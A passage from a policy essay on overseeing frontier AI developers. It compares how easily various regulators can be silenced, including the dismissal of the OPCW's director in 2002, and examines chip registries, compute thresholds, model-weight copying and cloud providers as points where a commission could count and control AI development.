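The AI Office is part of a European Commission department, so it is not independent of the Commission. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States. In August 2025 Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the country. The US government can't dismiss Commission officials, but it can use measures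 like these to put pressure on those who have to approve a decision.

The EU's authority also covers only its own market, so the AI Office can stop a company from selling a model in Paris but not from training it in Texas or supplying it to the Pentagon.

### An international agency

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the agency would check that national rules were adequate and enforced. It would also promote research and help countries share the benefits of AI.

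Countries would have a strong reason to join, because those without a certified regulatory system could not import the most advanced AI chips. Belfield expects the agency to grow slowly out of existing cooperation between national testing institutes, and says building such institutions might take decades. He wrote before Trump revoked Biden's reporting order, and without that order the United States might not qualify for certification under Belfield's plan.

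The ban on chip imports would also depend heavily on the United States, whose export controls Belfield wants to build on. An American president could ignore an adverse finding about an American company, or keep allowing chip sales to an ally that had failed certification. Ball sees no current path to global governance of AI while the United States and China are rivals. He also doubts that anyone could enforce worldwide limits without monitoring how people everywhere use AI. He recommends building domestic institutions that other countries could copy later.

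Even a working agency could lose its leader under pressure from a powerful member. This happened at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants and verifies the destruction of stockpiles under a treaty that took effect in 1997. In May 2000 the member states unanimously gave its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, a second four-year term, which would have run until 2005.

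Early in 2002 the United States asked Bustani to resign. John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, went to The Hague to tell him in person. American officials accused him of mismanaging the organization's money, demoralizing its staff and acting without consulting its members. The OPCW did have serious financial trouble, but Bustani blamed much of it on members that paid late, and he refused to resign.

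In March 2002 the United States asked the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council to declare no confidence in Bustani. The motion got 17 votes, with 5 against and 18 abstentions, and failed because it needed 28, two-thirds of all the council's members. The United States then called a special meeting of all the member states, where a decision needs only two-thirds of those who vote for or against. The United States paid about 22% of the OPCW's budget and had threatened to withhold its contribution. On April 22, 48 countries voted to dismiss Bustani, 7 voted against and 43 abstained.

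The 48 countries made up about a third of the membership but cast 87% of the votes that counted. If the rule had required two-thirds of all the roughly 145 members, the United States would have needed 97 votes, and only 98 countries took part. A minority of the members was therefore able to remove Bustani in April, a month after the council's stricter rule had protected him.

Bustani appealed to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled that his dismissal was unlawful. It found that he had received no procedural safeguards, and that the heads of international organizations could not work independently if members could end their fixed terms at will. It awarded him his pay for the rest of his term and €50,000 in further damages. By then his successor, Rogelio Pfirter of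 Argentina, had been in office for about a year.

The two sides still disagree about why Bustani was removed. He had been encouraging Iraq to join the chemical-weapons treaty, which would have obliged it to declare any such weapons and admit OPCW inspectors. He believed Washington wanted him gone because inspections might have weakened its case for an invasion. Bolton and other officials said the reason was his poor management. They also noted that the UN Security Council had already created a separate inspection team for Iraq, which returned there in November 2002. But a former deputy of Bolton's told the Associated Press in 2005 that Bolton had thought Bustani "had to go", particularly because of his plans for Iraq.

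Both explanations may be partly true, since a government can dislike both a manager's record and his policy. The vote doesn't settle the question, because the members dismissed Bustani before any neutral body had examined the charges. No one can know whether his inspectors would have changed the decision to invade in March 2003. The invading forces found none of the large weapons stockpiles that American officials had described.

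An AI agency's treaty could better protect its director by requiring a majority of all members for a dismissal and keeping the director in office until a tribunal had ruled on the charges, within perhaps 60 days. Removing an incompetent director would take longer, but a deputy could run the finances in the meantime. The agency would also need enough reserves to operate for about a year if its largest contributor stopped paying.

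### Who can silence each body

In a crisis, a president may need an overseer to stay quiet for only a few weeks. It therefore matters whose consent the president would need for this, and whether the president could get the same result without anyone's consent.

| Body | Whose consent would silence it | What a president could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | A majority of the house or houses that created it | Withhold information and fight subpoenas |
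| Federal judge | A higher court, or Congress by changing the law | Tell officials not to bring the case |
| State regulator | Congress, a court or the state's own leaders | Deny access to classified evidence |
| Private regulator | The commission that licenses it | Replace the commissioners, if they are federal |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | Threaten tariffs or other penalties |
| International agency | As many members as its voting rules require | Withhold money or refuse entry to inspectors |

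A federally licensed private regulator is the easiest to silence, because a president who controls the commission may need nobody else's consent. Judges are the hardest to remove, but the executive can keep a case from reaching them. A congressional committee's power and its willingness to act depend on the majority party. In January 1977 the House's Democratic majority stripped the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of its power, months before Congress abolished it. After the 2026 elections, a committee of the incoming Democratic Congress would have a strong motive to question Trump, but a committee led by the president's own party might stay silent without any pressure.

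None of these bodies could replace a licensing commission, since most of them can't stop a release nationwide on their own initiative. But they could make it harder to keep a danger secret. Congress could require a developer to send each serious incident report to the commission, the leaders of both parties on the relevant committees, and the attorneys general of the states most affected. If the president dismissed the commissioners the next day, the committees could still hold hearings and the attorneys general could sue.

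Sending incident reports to more recipients would mean more leaks, and a report that described an unrepaired flaw could help attackers. The developer could hold back the technical details for a short, fixed time, as security researchers often do when they find a flaw in software. Reports of classified incidents would have to go to Congress alone. The recipients would see only what the developer chose to report, so they would need a way to check for training runs and models that it had left out.

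## The AI supply chain: what a commission can count and reach

Nuclear inspectors can weigh nuclear material to look for what the owner left out of its reports. Every nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are scarce, hard to produce and radioactive, so a government can find out roughly how much a plant holds. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. A commission could count chips fairly well, but a trained model is a file that people can copy without training it again.

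### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material with which it can't rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). Both figures allow for losses in manufacture. Critics consider them too high, and the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier proposal to cut them to about an eighth. American rules are stricter. The top category in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Material Control and Accounting Amendments* (2002) starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

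The IAEA also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Plutonium metal would take about 7 to 10 days and low-enriched uranium 3 to 12 months, so inspectors have to detect a loss of plutonium much sooner.

Plants find losses by comparing their books with what they can measure, a method that the NRC's *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting* sets out. Suppose a plant starts the period with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30. Its books should show 90 kilograms. If staff measure only 89.7, the inventory difference is 300 grams:

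Inventory difference = (beginning inventory + additions − removals) − ending inventory

A store of sealed items should have a difference of zero. At a plant that processes material, the difference is rarely zero, because instruments are imprecise and some material stays in the pipes. Its staff therefore calculate how much error to expect. For the most sensitive category, they investigate when the difference is at least 200 grams of plutonium and at least three times the standard error. If the largest differences remain unexplained, the plant has to shut down, clean out its equipment and measure everything again.

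This method can miss a theft small enough to look like measurement error, and old records may be poor. A 2014 Army War College report put the amount of material unaccounted for in the American weapons program at nearly six tons. But inspectors at least know which materials matter and roughly how much of each is dangerous.

In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear policy scholar Ankit Panda points out that physics lets inspectors set a significant quantity of nuclear material mostly in advance. They can't do the same for compute, because a model's abilities also depend on its data, design and training methods. Panda adds that governments have always held the nuclear material in weapons programs, whereas private firms develop, make and distribute most compute.

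### From the lithography machine to the user

| Stage | Who holds it | Where | Can anyone count it? | What a US commission could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography machines | One maker, ASML | Netherlands | Yes, a few dozen a year | Nothing directly |
| AI chips | Five main chip families; TSMC manufactures most of the leading chips | Mostly designed in the US and made in Taiwan; some Chinese | Yes at the factory, less easily after resale | Records of American designers and buyers |
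| Data centers and clouds | Five American companies own 71% of AI compute | Many countries | Yes, if they are large | Sites in the US, by license and inspection |
| Large training runs | A handful of developers | Mainly the US and China | Yes, with reliable logs | Runs by American developers |
| Model weights | The developer, or anyone if they are open | Anywhere | No | Security before release |
| Distillation | Anyone who can question a model | Anywhere | Partly, from the developer's records | The developer's monitoring of its customers |
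| Fine-tuning | Anyone with the weights, and some customers | Anywhere | Only on a hosted service | Conditions on the hosted service |
| Use | Hundreds of millions of people | Worldwide | Only on a hosted service | Conditions on the service, and incident reports |

ASML is the only company that makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns on silicon, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to ship them to China. Belfield compares the AI chip supply chain with trade in sensitive nuclear goods. Each good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three, mostly in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

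After chips leave the factory, outsiders can only estimate where they are. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported an estimate of the world's AI computing power from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks it. Epoch AI converts other chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. It had to rely on financial reports and analysts' estimates because exact sales figures are often unavailable.

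Belfield proposes a registry that would track each advanced chip from the factory to the scrapyard. It could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors could then audit a random sample, since anyone hiding a frontier training run would have to hide thousands of chips. They could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply, which takes longer if the chip is farther away than its owner claims.

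A registry would still have gaps. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that smuggled chips may leave no formal records and that governments may refuse to list chips in sensitive military data centers. If Congress exempted the Pentagon's computers, a commission could not tell whether a missing shipment had gone to a smuggler or to a classified project.

Data centers are easier to find because they are large and use a lot of electricity. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But the owner is often not the developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used compute equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and that both rented nearly all of that compute.

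By the same estimates, the five leading developers used about 6 million of the 15 million in the world, or some two-fifths. A commission that watched only those developers would miss most of the computing power. The estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind alone runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million. By comparison, a nuclear plant may have to explain a discrepancy of a few hundred grams of nuclear material.

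Compute is also harder to audit than metal, because it leaves nothing to weigh. An inspector who arrives in March has only logs to show what a chip did in January, and small gaps in those logs matter. A million H100s running all year at about 40% of their top speed, which is typical for training, would perform roughly 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If inspectors accounted for 99% of that, the remaining 1% would still be enough for a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in several American proposals.

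After training, a model's weights are easy to copy and move. According to Barnett, developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it, and the weights of the top open models take up about 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. By contrast, a country that has built one nuclear bomb needs several more kilograms of plutonium to build another.

Someone who can't get a model's weights may still copy some of its abilities through distillation, by training another model on its answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this can produce a comparable model with much less compute, perhaps below a regulatory threshold. People can also change a released model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. This typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, or less than 10²⁴ FLOP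 for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

A commission could require a developer to look for customers who send suspicious numbers of questions, and to check what customers train models to do on the developer's servers. But if a user downloads an open-weight model and trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests, no company can notice. An inspector would need to search private computers to find the modified model, and few people would accept such searches.

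### Whether large training runs stay visible

Belfield accepts critics' description of a finished AI model as intangible software, but points out that training one takes expensive equipment and a lot of electricity. When he wrote, the most capable systems took months to train, and a company attempted such a run only once or twice a year. He estimated that by 2030 a run could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power. No university or start-up could pay for that, so regulators could concentrate on five to ten large companies. Belfield compares training to uranium enrichment, where inspectors monitor the enrichment process itself.

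Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to frontier development. He agrees that governments can still monitor chips and large training runs, but describes several ways they could lose that ability. For instance, the weights of a comparable model may soon be free to download. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

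Other measurements suggest a longer delay. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a finding that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show. If that applied to Epoch AI's general index, the true delay would be closer to eight months.

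If a commission refused a license for a closed model in June, people could probably download a model with similar abilities by the following February at the latest, based on these figures. Many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which don't need an American license to release them.

The refusal might still be worthwhile. Network defenders could use the model privately during those months to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything as good, as Anthropic's partners were doing with Mythos 5. A few months would help much less against a biological threat, since developing and distributing a new vaccine usually takes longer. A commission should therefore ask what anyone could do with the delay before deciding how much a refusal is worth.

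Developers might also split a training run among several sites, each too small for inspectors to monitor. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters, or asking internet providers to look for unusual data traffic between sites. Each could work for a while, but the last two would also mean monitoring many more people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

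A trained model can also become more capable if it runs longer on each problem, and a threshold based on training compute doesn't include this extra computing. This gap may be smaller than it looks, because if a dangerous result takes a great deal of computing, people may be able to produce it only in large data centers that inspectors can find.

Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or distributed training advanced. His argument seems strongest for the first model to reach a new level of ability, because training it is very expensive. The leaks help imitators more. A commission would have its best chance to act before and during that first training run, so a license that applies only at release would come rather late.

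### How a fixed threshold decays

Compute thresholds become a less reliable guide to a model's abilities as developers learn to train models more efficiently. To measure this gain in efficiency, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) takes the ability of a leading model, identifies later models that matched it with less training compute, and fits a line through at least three models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) uses the common estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. Barnett cites estimates of this factor ranging from 3 to 60.

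If a model needs compute C today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, an equally capable model will need C/gᵗ after t years. The table applies this formula to a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. The last column assumes that developers run H100s at about 40% of their top speed.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed in three years | H100s needed to train it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
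| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | About 32,000 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 1,200 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | About 150 |

A site with 32,000 chips needs an industrial power supply, but 150 chips could fit in one room, and a developer with newer chips would need even fewer. If Congress left the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, after three years someone could train today's frontier model with one twenty-seventh of that amount or less, without having to apply.

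Models with similar abilities can be trained with very different amounts of compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, though it labels this figure speculative. For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in January 2026, it estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/86 as much. The two models have nearly the same score on Epoch AI's index. A regulator using a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5, which used about a seventeenth of that amount. This pair doesn't establish a general rate, since xAI may have used its compute wastefully and Moonshot had earlier models to learn from.

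A threshold also has two purposes that conflict as efficiency improves. A threshold meant to find new dangers should rise as developers spend more, so that it covers only the few largest runs, as Belfield intends. But to control a known danger, such as help with making a pathogen, the threshold should fall as that ability becomes cheaper to reproduce. It would then eventually cover universities and small companies, and the commission might have hundreds of applicants instead of five. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) draws a similar conclusion for treaties, that inspectors would have to monitor more and more compute or start with a large share of it.

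Sara Hooker, a researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". But officials can apply them before a model exists, which they can't do with tests of ability. A commission could use a high compute threshold to decide which training runs need permission to start, and tests of ability to decide which finished models need a license for release. The tests would cover a model like Kimi K2.5 if an American company made it, even if the company had used little compute.

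The commission would also need to update its compute threshold regularly. The White House could delay each update through its review of agency rules, leaving the old threshold in force. Congress could instead write a yearly reduction into the statute and let the commission vote to stop it. The threshold would then keep falling even if the commission lost its quorum or the White House blocked its rules.

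Controls on compute might also slow the decay a little. Researchers need chips to test new ideas, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* points out, and OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025. But once researchers publish a better method, others can use it without repeating the experiments. AI systems could also speed up this research as they take over more of it.

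### Cloud providers as intermediaries

A commission looking for unreported training runs could ask cloud providers, the companies that rent out AI chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these providers act as intermediaries between regulators and developers, much as banks must identify customers, keep records and refuse some transactions under money-laundering laws. A cloud provider would protect models on its machines from theft, record how much compute each customer used, check some of what customers declared, and cut off those who broke the rules.

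Cloud providers already have much of the information needed to identify large training runs, because they bill customers for usage and monitor their hardware. Heim and colleagues think providers could develop ways to distinguish these runs from the ordinary use of a finished model, and to estimate how much compute each run took. But without access to a customer's code and data, providers can't see what data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Further research might let customers prove such facts without revealing everything else. Until then, inspectors could use cloud records to establish that a run had taken place, but they would have to ask the developer what the run had produced.

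President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which is no longer in force, called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The requirement did not cover American customers, although a domestic developer could also carry out a dangerous training run. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to anyone using frontier levels of compute.

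A developer might avoid notice by splitting a training run among several cloud providers so that none of them saw the whole run. A commission that received records from all of them could add up the parts. It would have more trouble with Google, Meta and SpaceX because they train models in their own data centers and would be reporting on themselves. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover this internal use, but inspectors would have to check those reports more closely than a cloud provider's reports on its customers.

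Cloud providers may also have a financial interest in their customers. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and supplies it, which gives it two reasons not to cut the company off, yet Amazon researchers found the flaw that led to the June suspension. This is some evidence that a supplier with a stake in a developer can still be a useful source of information, though Amazon might be less helpful about a problem that only it could see.

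Penalties can make companies too cautious. A bank that risks a large fine for missing a criminal may report many harmless payments or close the accounts of customers who merely look suspicious. A cloud provider might likewise refuse a foreign university or a small laboratory to avoid a penalty. Congress could reduce this risk by applying the duties only to very large computing jobs and letting customers appeal to the commission. Foreign governments would also need similar rules, because a developer could otherwise avoid the duties by renting chips in another country.

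### Who can press on which link

Under most of the proposals in Congress, the official or body in charge would control one link in this chain, usually a model's release, while the executive can act on several. The Commerce Department controls chip exports and can restrict exports of model weights, and in June it used the same law to bar foreigners from using two Anthropic models. The Pentagon can put conditions on what it buys and tell its contractors which suppliers to avoid. None of these measures requires a civilian commission to find that a model is unsafe.

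Pressure on one company can also spread along the supply chain. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell services to the military, and Anthropic rents nearly all of its compute from companies like these. If Hegseth's February ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic had taken full effect, the company might have lost access to that compute as well as its customers, even if a commission had licensed all its models.

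Control over advanced chips seems enough to give a commission power over every frontier developer, even though chips are only one link in a long supply chain. A few companies make them, and frontier developers can't do without them. Belfield would let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepted oversight of its training. If Congress gave a commission that decision for American buyers, the commission could stop a developer from growing without having to find its weights or track its users.

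The commission could even use the chips to enforce its decisions. Belfield describes a design in which a chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a signed approval. A commission could then halt an unauthorized training run remotely by withholding approval. But whoever signs the approvals could also stop anything else running on those chips, which may include hospital software or a bank's fraud checks. A president who could replace the commissioners might therefore gain the power to shut down much of the economy. Requiring a court order before anyone could withhold approval would reduce this danger but make the commission somewhat slower to act.

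Control over new chips would also do little about the millions that companies already own. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because newer ones soon replace them. Being refused new chips would therefore hurt a company that wants to stay at the frontier. It would matter much less to someone reproducing last year's model, since that takes fewer chips each year and can be done with old ones. The commission would have the most power over the largest developers, which are also the easiest for it to inspect, and the least over those reproducing earlier models.

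Concentration at the top of the supply chain makes control possible, but who exercises it depends on the law. The executive currently controls exports and can use that power for purposes other than safety. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licenses. Many of the important factories are also in other countries, so an American commission would need cooperation from foreign governments, and the president conducts diplomacy with them. The chip case therefore shows that a commission could have real power if Congress gave it part of this control, but not that it would have such power if Congress only let it license model releases.

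There are good reasons to leave most export decisions with the executive, which has to weigh them against intelligence, trade and alliances. For its own work, a commission would need only a domestic registry of advanced chips, cloud records of very large computing jobs, and authority over the largest training runs in the United States. Congress could require the Commerce Department to share its information on chip exports so that the commission could tell a declared sale from a missing shipment.

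Congress would also have to consider that officials who failed to persuade the commission to suspend a model could get much the same result by cutting off access to the computers it runs on. The confirmation deadline proposed earlier would apply to orders that cut off a model's users. To prevent this workaround, Congress could extend the deadline to any order that cuts off a licensed developer's cloud services or chip supply, with an exception for a developer that was sending chips or weights to a foreign army.
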